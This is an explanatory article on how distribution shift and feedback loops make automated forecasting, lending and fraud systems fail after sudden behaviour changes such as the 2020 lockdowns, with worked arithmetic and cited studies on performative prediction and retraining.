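# Feedback cascades in automated decision systems after sudden population-wide change

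## Background: sudden shifts, automated reactions and feedback

In a feedback cascade, one system's response to a change triggers responses in other systems, and some of those responses affect the first system in turn. Cascades can start in automated decision systems when a whole population changes its behaviour at once, as in a lockdown, a bank panic or a rush to sell shares. The software that places orders, approves loans or blocks payments relies on records of past behaviour, and it keeps acting on those records after people's behaviour has changed.

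Suppose a grocery shop uses software to order its stock. In a normal week it sells 100 packs of toilet paper, and the software orders 100 more. Then the government announces a lockdown, and customers who usually buy one pack buy three or four. On Monday, with stock dropping fast, the software puts a "nearly sold out" label on the shop's website, which brings in more buyers. By Tuesday evening the shop has sold all 150 packs it had, including its reserve. From these two days of sales, the software calculates a rate of 75 packs a day, multiplies by seven and orders 525 from the wholesaler. The other shops in town run similar software, so the wholesaler receives fifty such orders that night. But households now have full cupboards and will need very little toilet paper next month.

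The story has five links:

1. People change their behaviour.
2. The model errs. It projects two days of stocking up as if they were lasting demand.
3. The system acts on the error, and the order goes out without anyone looking at it.
4. The action alters the data or sets off other systems. The label adds to the sales figures from which the software computes its next order, and the order itself is an input to the wholesaler's software.
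5. A higher-level system takes in the combined effect. This can be any market, supply chain, agency or infrastructure that receives the output of many decision systems together. Here it is the wholesaler and, behind it, the paper mill.

The shop is hypothetical, but similar disruptions occurred in 2020. Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* that products related to covid-19 filled the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries in less than a week. ScienceAlert, citing reporting from the same magazine, described an online retailer whose AI was ordering stock that no longer matched what was selling. A cascade can stop at any stage, and firms reported different degrees of disruption. One consultancy told Heaven that "automation is in tailspin", while other firms described systems that were just about holding up, with staff correcting them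 by hand.

### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that turns data about people or markets into actions (approve, order, sell, flag) without a person deciding each case. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which the system receives an input x, computes a prediction ŷ = f(x), and applies a decision rule. The simplest rule is to act only if ŷ is above a threshold τ. For a lender, x is its data on the applicant, ŷ is the estimated chance of repayment, and the system approves the loan if ŷ is above τ.

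The definition covers systems whose function f comes from machine learning and those whose f is a rule someone wrote years ago, such as "reorder when fewer than 50 packs remain". It also covers AI agents, meaning software built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself. A system falls outside the definition if a person makes each decision. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) describes such a system at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, where software recommends clothes but human stylists decide what to send. When customers' tastes changed suddenly in the pandemic, the stylists could compensate for outdated recommendations.

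Thresholds turn small changes in scores into all-or-nothing changes in decisions. If a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.80, and a thousand applicants score between 0.80 and 0.82, a drop of 0.03 in everyone's score turns a thousand approvals into refusals.

### What shifts

A distribution describes how often each value, or combination of values, occurs. If x is the inputs and y is the outcome the system is built to predict, P(x) is the frequency of each input and P(y|x) is the frequency of each outcome among cases with that input. Their product is the full distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x). Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to build the system and the data it now receives, and it can come from a change in either factor.

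In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Let x be the number of customers in the shop on a given day and y the number of packs they buy. On an ordinary day 56 customers buy 14 packs, or about 100 packs a week. On the eve of the lockdown 120 customers buy 30. One customer in four still buys a pack, so a model that had learned this relation would predict the day's sales correctly. But if no day in its records had more than 70 customers, the model may not have learned that the relation holds at 120.

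In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now leads to a different outcome. The usual 56 customers come in but buy 42 packs. The model still predicts 14, as it always has for 56 customers, which is 28 too low. In a lockdown, the two kinds of shift will often occur together.

Concept shift is the harder of the two to detect because it can leave the inputs unchanged. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case of a classifier that sorts pictures of cats and dogs when the two labels swap overnight. The pictures are the same as before, so nobody could find the change without seeing the new labels.

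Much of the technical literature calls these changes "drift". *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y|x) real drift, and it measures a drift's width as the distance between its start and end. An abrupt drift has zero width. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a time, with more and more observations coming from the new one. A lockdown is close to abrupt, at least for a model updated once a month.

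### Where the shift comes from

Exogenous shift comes from the outside world and would have happened without the system. Endogenous shift is the system's own doing. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both into one line:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

Here θ is the model in use, D(θ) is the distribution that results from using it, and P_t is what the outside world contributes at time t. The weight α_t, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. The shift is purely exogenous when α_t is 1 and purely endogenous when it is 0. Lee and Zrnic argue that real cases are rarely purely one or the other.

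*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a good example of the endogenous kind. A lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts granting loans by footwear, so applicants start buying Oxfords. With invented numbers, suppose half the applicants originally wear Oxfords and 95% of them repay, while the other half wear sneakers and 75% of them repay. Once everyone wears Oxfords, the repayment rate among Oxford-wearers falls to 85%, even though nobody's finances have changed apart from what they spent on shoes. P(x) has changed because nobody wears sneakers anymore, and P(y|x) has changed because applicants in Oxfords are now less likely to repay.

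What shifts is a separate question from what caused it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use hospitals to show this. An ageing population is an exogenous shift. A triage system that changes which patients turn up, while symptoms still point to the same conditions, causes an endogenous covariate shift. A model that flags patients likely to be readmitted causes an endogenous concept shift when those patients then get follow-up care that keeps them at home.

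In the shop, the lockdown is exogenous and the effect of the website label is endogenous. The till records only their sum.

### Damping and reinforcing loops

In a feedback loop, a system's output alters its later input. The label is part of such a loop because sales reduce stock, low stock triggers the label, and the label raises sales. The shop's order to the wholesaler is instead part of a chain, in which one system's output feeds the next and nothing returns.

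That loop is reinforcing, since each cycle adds to the original change. Suppose the software instead responded to low stock by limiting each customer to one pack. Heavy buying would then trigger the limit, which would reduce buying. This is a damping loop, which works against the change that started it. Engineers call reinforcing feedback positive and damping feedback negative, whether the results are good or bad. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, warn that other fields use the same two words for good and bad results.

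### Loop gain

Suppose the shop has a much larger stockroom, so that it does not sell out at once, and the lockdown makes people buy 100 packs more than usual. The lower stock puts the label in front of more visitors, who buy another 50 packs because of it. Those 50 lower the stock further and lead to another 25, then 12.5, and so on. Each trip round this reinforcing loop produces half the change of the trip before. This ratio is the loop gain, written κ (kappa), and here κ = 0.5.

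For a shock of size 1 the total effect is the sum

S = 1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …

Multiply every term by κ and the result is κS = κ + κ² + κ³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves S − κS = 1, and therefore

S = 1 / (1 − κ).

The step is valid only if the later terms shrink towards zero, which for a reinforcing loop means κ is below 1. With κ = 0.5 the sum is 2, so the shop sells 200 extra packs instead of 100. With κ = 0.8 the sum is 5. With κ = 1 each trip around the loop adds as much as the shock, so the sum has no limit. Above 1, each trip adds more than the last.

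| κ | Shock | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Total after 10 trips | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100 | −50 | 25 | −12.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51.2 | 457 | 500 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 144 | 172.8 | 3,215 | no limit |

The line for −0.5 is a damping loop, such as the one-pack limit, and it shrinks the shock by a third. (A warning about words: LibreTexts, an online library of open textbooks, gives "gain" as the electrical engineer's name for the whole multiplier 1/(1 − κ). Loop gain means κ, the factor for a single trip.)

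The multiplier is very sensitive to κ when κ is near 1. Raising κ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising κ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 to 10. At κ = 0.95, the multiplier is 20. A loop that seemed harmless in ordinary times may become a serious problem if its participants become only slightly more responsive.

κ is also a product of the links in the loop. If each extra pack sold puts the label in front of ten more visitors, and one visitor in twenty buys a pack on account of it, then κ = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Halving either number halves κ. In a loop with κ = 0.8, halving any one link brings κ down to 0.4 and the multiplier from 5 to about 1.7, which is why it can be enough to weaken a loop at whichever point is easiest to reach.

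Automation can remove the time people have to intervene in a feedback loop, even if it leaves κ unchanged. A loop with κ = 0.8 needs about 20 trips to come within 1% of its final total. If each trip runs through weekly orders and human buyers, that takes about 20 weeks, and somebody will presumably notice. If each trip runs through programs that respond within a second, it takes about 20 seconds.

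The formula assumes a constant κ, which real loops seldom have. With κ at 1 or above, growth continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as empty shelves, buyers running out of money or an exchange halting trading. Pagan and colleagues note that such a limit can settle a reinforcing loop at a stable level. They add that damping feedback does not guarantee stability either. With κ at −1.2, for example, each correction overshoots and the swings widen, so a shock of 100 becomes −120, then 144, then −173.

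### Why a whole population is different

Forecasting software can handle people's constant changes of habit because the changes are mostly unrelated. One household goes on holiday while another has guests. Suppose 10,000 customers each buy an average of one pack a month, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of one pack. If they decide independently, the typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of customers, so it is 100 packs, or 1% of the expected 10,000. If every customer buys one extra pack in the same month, the total is off by 10,000 packs, a hundred times the usual error, even though each customer's change is ordinary.

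Customers don't all have to change together for the forecast to become much less accurate. If the correlation between any two customers' purchases is only 0.01, too small to notice in a pair of households, the typical error in the total rises from 100 packs to about 1,000. Nearly all of the forecast's accuracy comes from individual errors cancelling out, which they do only while they are independent.

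The same arithmetic applies to wholesalers. A wholesaler who supplies fifty shops ships 5,000 packs in a normal week. If one shop's software goes wrong and orders 525 packs instead of 100, total orders rise to 5,425 and the wholesaler covers the excess from reserve. If all fifty go wrong on the same night, orders rise to 26,250. Each shop has made the same mistake as in the first case, but a reserve that could cover one such mistake now has to cover fifty. Shops also cannot borrow from their neighbours or compare their figures with those of a normal district, because no district is normal that week.

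### Neither AI nor malfunction

The shop's software does one division and one multiplication, and uses no machine learning. An engineer who checked the software at any of the fifty shops or at the wholesaler that Tuesday would have found it working as written. Each system can meet its specification while the cascade runs through all of them, because the problem is in how their outputs and inputs connect.

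Something similar happened without software on London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. On its opening day, 90,000 people crossed it and it began to sway visibly. People who are just trying to keep their balance are enough to cause this, according to Scientific American's *Crowds Walking Can Make A Bridge Sway*. They place their feet to steady themselves, and the sideways push of those steps can increase the sway. The first explanation was that walkers had fallen into step, but there is little evidence for this. *Emergence of London Millennium Bridge Instability* (2021) cites an estimate that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. On average, each added pedestrian cancelled a little of the bridge's damping, so the instability appeared only once the number of walkers reached a critical level. Engineers fixed the problem by adding dampers, and people didn't have to change how they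 walked.

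## How a change in people's behaviour makes a model wrong

A model's average error depends on which cases it meets and on how far off it is in each kind of case. If e(x) is the average error on cases with input x, then

average error = Σ P(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs. Covariate shift changes the weights P(x) and leaves each e(x) alone. Concept shift changes e(x) itself.

A change in the mix of inputs a model receives, called covariate shift, can raise its average error. Suppose a model predicts from the address how many minutes a home delivery will take. In town, where 90% of orders come from, it is off by 2 minutes on average. In the villages it is off by 10, because its training data contain few village deliveries. The average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 minutes. Then a lockdown begins and half of all orders come from villages. The average error rises to 0.5 × 2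 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 minutes, although the model is no worse at any given address than before.

Suppose instead that the mix of orders stays the same but the traffic in town disappears, so the model is off by 6 minutes there. The average error is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 minutes. This is concept shift, since the same address now has a different delivery time. If the mix of orders and the traffic both change, the average error is 8 minutes.

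Covariate shift can also lower the error, if the new cases are easier. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two forecasting models on road traffic and found errors 28% to 55% lower outside rush hour than during it. A crisis is more likely to raise the error, because a sudden change in behaviour can make rare inputs common. Training minimises the average error on old data, so inputs that were rare in those data have little effect on the model.

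### Empty roads near a fire

On 6 December 2017 the Skirball fire closed Interstate 405 in Los Angeles. A reporter covering the fires asked Waze, a navigation app, for another route to the Getty Center museum. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) describes how the app showed no sign of the fire and proposed back streets through the neighbourhood of Bel Air, where a police officer was stopping cars because the road led into the fire.

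If the usual explanation is right, this was concept shift. Waze directs drivers to routes with little traffic, which are normally quick. That morning, some streets were empty because the residents had fled, and drivers could not get through at all.

There is better evidence that apps misdirected drivers than there is about why they did so. It includes the reporter's own test and drivers' complaints about Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) cites officials who said some drivers had ended up in neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. According to Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017), officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that apps had directed there. ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* reports similar trouble during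 the Getty and Palisades fires.

USA Today pointed to Waze's practice of moving drivers onto quieter streets as the cause. A city councilman, Koretz (2017), wrote in a motion two days after the incident that the apps had recommended evacuated streets "because the data indicated there was no traffic". KPCC described this explanation only as a possibility, and added that nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. These accounts include no routing records or count of the drivers, and none mentions an injury. The police did not allege a general fault. CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) quotes an officer who advised people to use the apps "with caution" near the fires.

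Delay was part of the problem. City officials told KPCC that reports of road closures went through several checks before they reached Waze. A Waze spokesperson told USA Today that the app would normally show such areas as off limits within an hour or two, and by Thursday it had marked about 110 closed road segments. Once those were on the map, choosing the emptier open road was a sensible rule again. The usual relation between traffic and travel time had stopped holding only because the inputs left out the evacuation. Much concept shift probably happens this way, when something that nobody recorded because it had never varied suddenly varies.

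### A fraud detector whose customers change

Most bank customers are honest, so a small change in how honest customers behave can overwhelm a fraud detector with false alarms. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments. When a lockdown begins, people who used to pay in local shops start buying online, in larger amounts and from sellers they have never used before. The detector flags payments with these patterns as likely fraud, so its false-flag rate rises to 2%.

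| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,995 | 19,980 |
| Total alerts | 5,895 | 20,880 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 4% |
| Share of all payments classified correctly | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Fraud has not changed at all, and the detector still catches 90% of it. But the bank now has three and a half times as many alerts, and 24 out of 25 are false. In general, if π is the share of payments that are fraudulent, r the share of fraud caught and f the false-flag rate, then

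share of alerts that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, f is multiplied by almost 1 and r by almost 0, so the result depends almost entirely on f. The same arithmetic applies to hospital alerts and checks on benefit claims.

Both kinds of shift occur here. Unusual-looking payments have become more common, which changes P(x). A given unusual payment is also less likely to be fraud than it was a month ago, which changes P(y|x).

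The harm depends on what the bank does with an alert. If it blocks every flagged payment automatically, it now turns away 14,985 more honest payments a day. If it sends alerts to investigators who can check 6,000 a day, they could previously check every alert and find the 900 frauds among them. Now they can check only 29% of alerts, and if they pick at random, they find about 260 frauds. The bank then stops much less fraud, even though the detector still flags as much of it as before. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, which reflects very little of this harm.

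### Evidence from 2020

The pandemic made such failures common, but the published numbers vary a great deal in what they measure.

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which held about 88% of all UK bank assets. Nine of them (about 35%) reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020). Bholat and colleagues think the likely reason was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers pause or reduce payments), which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models. The banks rated themselves and could only call an effect small or large. The survey is therefore evidence that the problem was widespread, but it does not measure how much accuracy the models lost or whether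 any customer got a different decision as a result.

A more dramatic example comes from Instacart, an American grocery delivery firm. Its workers, called shoppers, collect customers' orders from ordinary supermarkets, and a model predicts whether they will find each item on the shelf. The model's accuracy is often said to have fallen from 93% to 61%. These figures come from a Fortune article, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), whose wording is harder to interpret. It describes a fall in "the accuracy of a metric used to evaluate how many items are found".

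That is probably the found rate, the share of ordered items that shoppers find. In *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados*, Instacart's technology chief, Mark Schaaf, told Acosta that the found rate was usually above 90% before the pandemic and dropped to 60% in late March. VentureBeat reported a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found. The found rate can fall even when the model is right, as when a customer orders flour despite a warning that it is nearly out of stock and the shopper finds none. But Instacart also used the model's predictions to hide items that were unlikely to be in the store, so a model that had adjusted at once would have hidden more of the missing flour. The 32-point drop is therefore good evidence that Instacart was offering items the shops did not have, but only indirect evidence of how wrong the model was.

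The clearest measurements come from electricity forecasting. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude tested the demand model used at EDF, the main French electricity provider, where they worked. It is a generalized additive model, which adds up separate effects, here those of temperature, time of year, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019, then compared it with several modified versions over three later periods, measuring average error as a percentage of actual demand.

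| Model | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Recent data weighted more heavily | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with the lockdown date built in | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Corrected with Italian lockdown data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |

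In the first month of lockdown, the standard model's error was three and a half times its usual size, and it nearly always predicted too much demand. This happened even though the previous day's demand was among its inputs, because the model had also learned a weekly pattern in which demand jumps from Sunday to Monday. Under lockdown, every day came to resemble a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues let the model adjust to the new data, the weight on the previous day's demand dropped most sharply for Mondays. In the meantime, EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

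All the models used the temperatures that actually occurred instead of weather forecasts, so errors in daily use would have been somewhat larger. This should have very little effect on the comparison between periods.

### Training on fresher data

The usual fix is to retrain the model on a shorter, more recent stretch of data, as Instacart did in 2020. Vanian reports that the company went from using several weeks of data to at most ten days, while VentureBeat reports that it went from 30 days to a week, and in some cases to three days. By June the metric was back to about 85%, and Schaaf later told Acosta that the found rate was above 90% again. The shorter window may have helped, but fuller shelves would have helped too, and nobody ran a model trained on the old window alongside the new one.

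A simple forecast shows what a shorter window costs. A shop predicts tomorrow's sales of some product as the average of the last n days. Sales average 100 a day, with random variation of about 20 (one standard deviation). The random error in the average is 20/√n, which is 3.8 for a 28-day window and 7.6 for a 7-day one. A quarter of the data means twice the noise. Now let average sales jump to 160 for two weeks and then go back to 100. Leaving the noise aside, the forecasts are off by these amounts:

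| Day of forecast | 28-day window | 7-day window |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the surge | −60 | −60 |
| After 7 days of surge | −45 | 0 |
| First day back to normal | +30 | +60 |
| After 7 normal days | +30 | 0 |
| After 14 normal days | +30 | 0 |
| After 28 normal days | 0 | 0 |

The short window recovers in a week but fails again when the surge ends. Its error that day is twice the long window's, because it contains only data from the surge. Whether the short window is worth using depends on how large the shift is compared with the noise. It is clearly worth using for a jump of 60, but with a jump of 5 the shop would mostly be reacting to random variation.

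Neither window helps on the first day. A ten-day window also includes at most two Saturdays and covers only a small part of the year, so a model trained on it alone loses any seasonal patterns it had learned. Obst and colleagues did not adjust the time-of-year effect when they carried over the Italian corrections, partly because they thought this would need at least a full year of data.

A gentler version keeps all the old data but gives them less weight as they age. In the French test this reduced the first month's error only from 4.83% to 3.94%. Obst and colleagues had chosen the rate of forgetting by its performance in the calm year before the test, and such a rate is likely to be too slow for a lockdown. The Kalman filter, a method that revises the weights on the model's effects after each new observation, did slightly better at 3.66%. The error fell to 2.73% when they built in the date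 of the lockdown and allowed a large revision on that day, so much of the improvement depended on human knowledge of the event.

The second failure can last much longer in forecasts that extend far ahead. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a model that predicts demand for the next 52 weeks and holds the general level of demand at its most recent estimate throughout. Such a forecast made in April 2020 would have carried that month's low demand into the following spring.

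Adding the missing input sometimes repairs a model better than shortening the window does. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) added data on people's mobility to day-ahead electricity forecasts and reported accuracy gains of nearly 25% to 40% over the lockdown. Mobility data also provides some early sign of the return to normal, since people start moving about again. The model still needs a few days of lockdown data to fit the relationship between mobility and demand.

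### Waiting for outcomes

Retraining a model requires inputs paired with their outcomes. If an outcome takes d days to become known, every complete pair available in the first d days after a shift in behaviour dates from before the shift, so retraining during that time, even every hour, only reproduces the old model.

The wait varies widely between systems. A grid operator knows the demand almost at once, and an Instacart shopper marks an item as found or not found during the order. A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until the monthly statement comes. A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays, and longer if the borrower has permission to skip payments. If the bank in the fraud example needed 30 days to confirm which payments were honest, it would generate about 450,000 extra false alerts before it had the first confirmed outcomes from the new period.

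Under covariate shift, the developer can in the meantime retrain on the old pairs, weighting each one by P_new(x)/P_old(x), which is how much more common its input has become. In the delivery example, village orders went from 10% to 50% of the total, so each old village delivery counts five times. This works only if the old data include some village deliveries. Reweighting does not help under concept shift, because the old outcomes are wrong for the new situation whatever their weights, and the developer cannot work out the new outcomes from the new inputs alone.

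The remaining options are to borrow outcomes from elsewhere or to change the decision rule. Italy went into lockdown a week before France, so Obst and colleagues adjusted the French model by the changes they had measured in Italy. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model and 2,674 for their best Kalman filter, which had no French lockdown data to learn from yet. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and by the third period the adjusted model's error was 6.09%, almost double that of the unadjusted model.

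In a later account of the pandemic, Instacart said it had instead adjusted the thresholds for showing an item while its models caught up, because the models need many observations and so respond slowly to abrupt shifts. A team can change a threshold in minutes. The fraud team could also raise theirs and get fewer alerts immediately, but they would miss more fraud, and without new outcomes they would be guessing how much more.

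### Newer forecasting models

Time-series foundation models may avoid some of this delay. Developers train these large neural networks on many data series, after which the networks can forecast a new series from its recent history, called the context, without further training. New behaviour affects the forecast as soon as it appears in the context.

Bishi and colleagues tested two forecasting models, Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, on data from 1,248 road sensors. In seven of nine comparisons, the models' forecasts were no worse under the shifted conditions. One exception was San Diego at weekends, where errors were 29% higher than on weekdays for Chronos-2 and 8% higher for TimesFM, though the TimesFM increase could be chance. A plain historical average beat both models. The weekend shift was the smallest of the three in that dataset by the usual statistical measures of distance, so the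 size of a shift was a poor guide to how much it increased errors.

They explain this by the way the models process their input. Each model rescales the recent history by its own mean and spread before forecasting, then reverses the rescaling. For any positive a and any b,

f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b.

If traffic falls by half everywhere and keeps its daily pattern, the forecast also falls by half, and the error relative to traffic stays the same. This is not guaranteed if the pattern changes, and the French lockdown changed both the pattern and the level. The argument also assumes that the history and the future have shifted together. On the first day of an abrupt change, the history still shows the earlier traffic level, so the model has no basis for lowering its forecast.

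Attempts at repair mostly failed. Bishi and colleagues tried test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself on incoming data while in use. Their version reduced one measure of error by 13% on weekdays but raised it by 8% at weekends, and Chronos-2's average weekend error rose from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per quarter of an hour. Shortening the context from 128 hours to 24 made both models less accurate and more than doubled their weekday errors, which is another form of the training-window trade-off. Training on weekend data did work. A conventional traffic model trained only on weekends was off by 15.6 vehicles, compared with 29.3 for the same model trained on an equal amount of weekday data. Switching to the historical average at weekends also worked, but weekends, unlike the first lockdown, are known in advance.

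This makes weekends an easier test than an abrupt break. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) lists nine earlier benchmarking efforts and marks all of them as lacking an analysis of extreme values. Testing the models on the spring of 2020 may not fill this gap, because they may have trained on data from that period and could forecast the lockdown well for that reason alone. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models, only about 6% of which had never appeared in any model's training data.

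## When decisions change the data a model is retrained on

Retraining repairs a model when the new data reflect a change in the outside world, but the new data may also reflect the model's own decisions. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the bank then retrains the model on a default that its forecast helped cause. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts.

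The loop gain can be positive or negative. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that predicts a high chance of death. Doctors may then withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. This prediction is self-fulfilling, so its gain is positive. The readmission model described earlier has a negative gain because follow-up care prevents some of the predicted readmissions.

### Stable and optimal models

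Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The distribution map D(θ) gives, for each possible model, the distribution of data that results from using it. Ordinary training treats the distribution as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues instead judge each model on the data it brings about, and define its performative risk as

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ),

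where the loss ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on one case. Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the cases.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this one produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces, and a model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

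The model that retraining leaves unchanged can differ from the model with the lowest error once each model's effect on the data is counted. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a lender whose applicants are half employees and half freelancers. Without a model, 70% of employees and 30% of freelancers would repay. The model predicts repayment rates of 50% + θ for employees and 50% − θ for freelancers, where θ is set in training. A larger θ gives employees better terms and freelancers worse ones, so the actual rates become 70% + 0.2θ and 30% − 0.2θ.

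| Model | Predicted, employees | Actual, employees | Predicted, freelancers | Actual, freelancers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is off by more than six percentage points for both groups and still has the smallest average error. Its exaggerated predictions push the actual rates towards 0% and 100%, and near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. This harms the freelancers, fewer of whom repay than under any other model in the table. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. A stable model can also do harm. The hospital model, for example, could pass every accuracy check because its predictions lead to the deaths it predicts.

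### When repeated retraining settles

In the usual practice, a firm uses a model, collects the resulting data, trains the best model for those data and puts it into use. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation:

θ_{t+1} = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t).

They prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < μ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the population, meaning the furthest the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The proof measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. If every customer buys three more packs, the distance is 3.
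- β limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, which is what pulls the model towards new parameters.
- μ is the least curvature of the loss. If the curve is steep on both sides of its lowest point, a given pull moves the model only a little.

When the model changes by one unit, the data change by at most ε, the gradient of the training loss changes by at most βε, and the retrained model changes by at most εβ/μ. The loop gain κ is therefore no larger in size than εβ/μ. If this limit is below 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before. If it is above 1, some loops still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues construct others that never do. Their guarantee for training on a finite sample is weaker, since it requires ε to be below μ/(2β) and brings the model only close to the stable one.

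For a model that forecasts an average using squared error, β and μ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. This means that raising the forecast by one pack must raise sales by less than one pack.

### A shock from outside

Lee and Zrnic extend the theory to their mixture of endogenous and exogenous shift, D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t, in which only the share 1 − α_t of the data responds to the model. They prove that each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most

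(1 − α_t)εβ/μ,

which again limits the loop gain.

Suppose a chain of shops forecasts daily sales per shop as last week's average over all its shops. In half of the shops, staff fill a display according to the forecast, and fuller displays sell more. These shops sell 20 packs plus 0.8 for every pack in the forecast. The other half keep the packs behind a counter and sell whatever outside demand happens to be. Each week,

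next forecast = 0.5 × (20 + 0.8 × current forecast) + 0.5 × outside demand.

With outside demand at 100, a forecast of 100 reproduces itself. Then a lockdown doubles outside demand to 200. To keep the example simple, the jump reaches the display shops only through the forecast. Here α = 0.5, ε = 0.8 and β/μ = 1, so κ = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The last column shows what happens if each pack in the forecast sells 2.5 packs in the display shops, which makes κ 1.25. (There the constant 20 becomes −150, so that a forecast of 100 is still at rest before the jump.)

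| Retraining | Forecast, κ = 0.4 | Forecast, κ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 170 | 213 |
| 3 | 178 | 291 |
| 4 | 181 | 388 |
| 10 | 183 | 1,763 |

In the first case, the direct effect of 50 packs grows to 50 / (1 − 0.4), or about 83 packs. In the second, each revision is a quarter larger than the one before.

A forecast of 183 looks correct because the shops sell 183 packs on average, but 33 of the 83 extra packs sell only because the forecast rose. Checking forecasts against sales therefore cannot reveal this share, which always equals κ in a loop of this kind. The first retraining does not reveal it either, since both columns show 150. The chain could estimate κ by dividing the second revision by the first, which gives 20/50 in one case and 62.5/50 in the other, but only if outside demand has stopped changing by then.

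Lee and Zrnic measure how well retraining keeps up by its regret, the total extra loss compared with using the stable model of each moment. They show that

regret ≤ L/(1 − κ) × (starting distance + total movement of the stable model),

where L limits how fast the risk changes with the model, and κ stands for the contraction factor at the smallest α. The more the target moves, the larger the regret can be.

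The feedback also increases how far the target moves. With a constant α, one change in the outside world moves the stable model by at most

(β/μ) × α × (size of the outside change) / (1 − κ).

For the chain, the target moves by 0.5 × 100 / 0.6 = 83 packs. The forecast is then 83 packs from its target, then 33, then 13, and so on, and these distances add up to 83 / 0.6 = 139. The multiplier 1/(1 − κ) applies twice, once to the movement of the target and once to the delay in reaching it. If κ were 0.9, the same direct effect of 50 packs would move the target by 500, and the distances would add up to 5,000.

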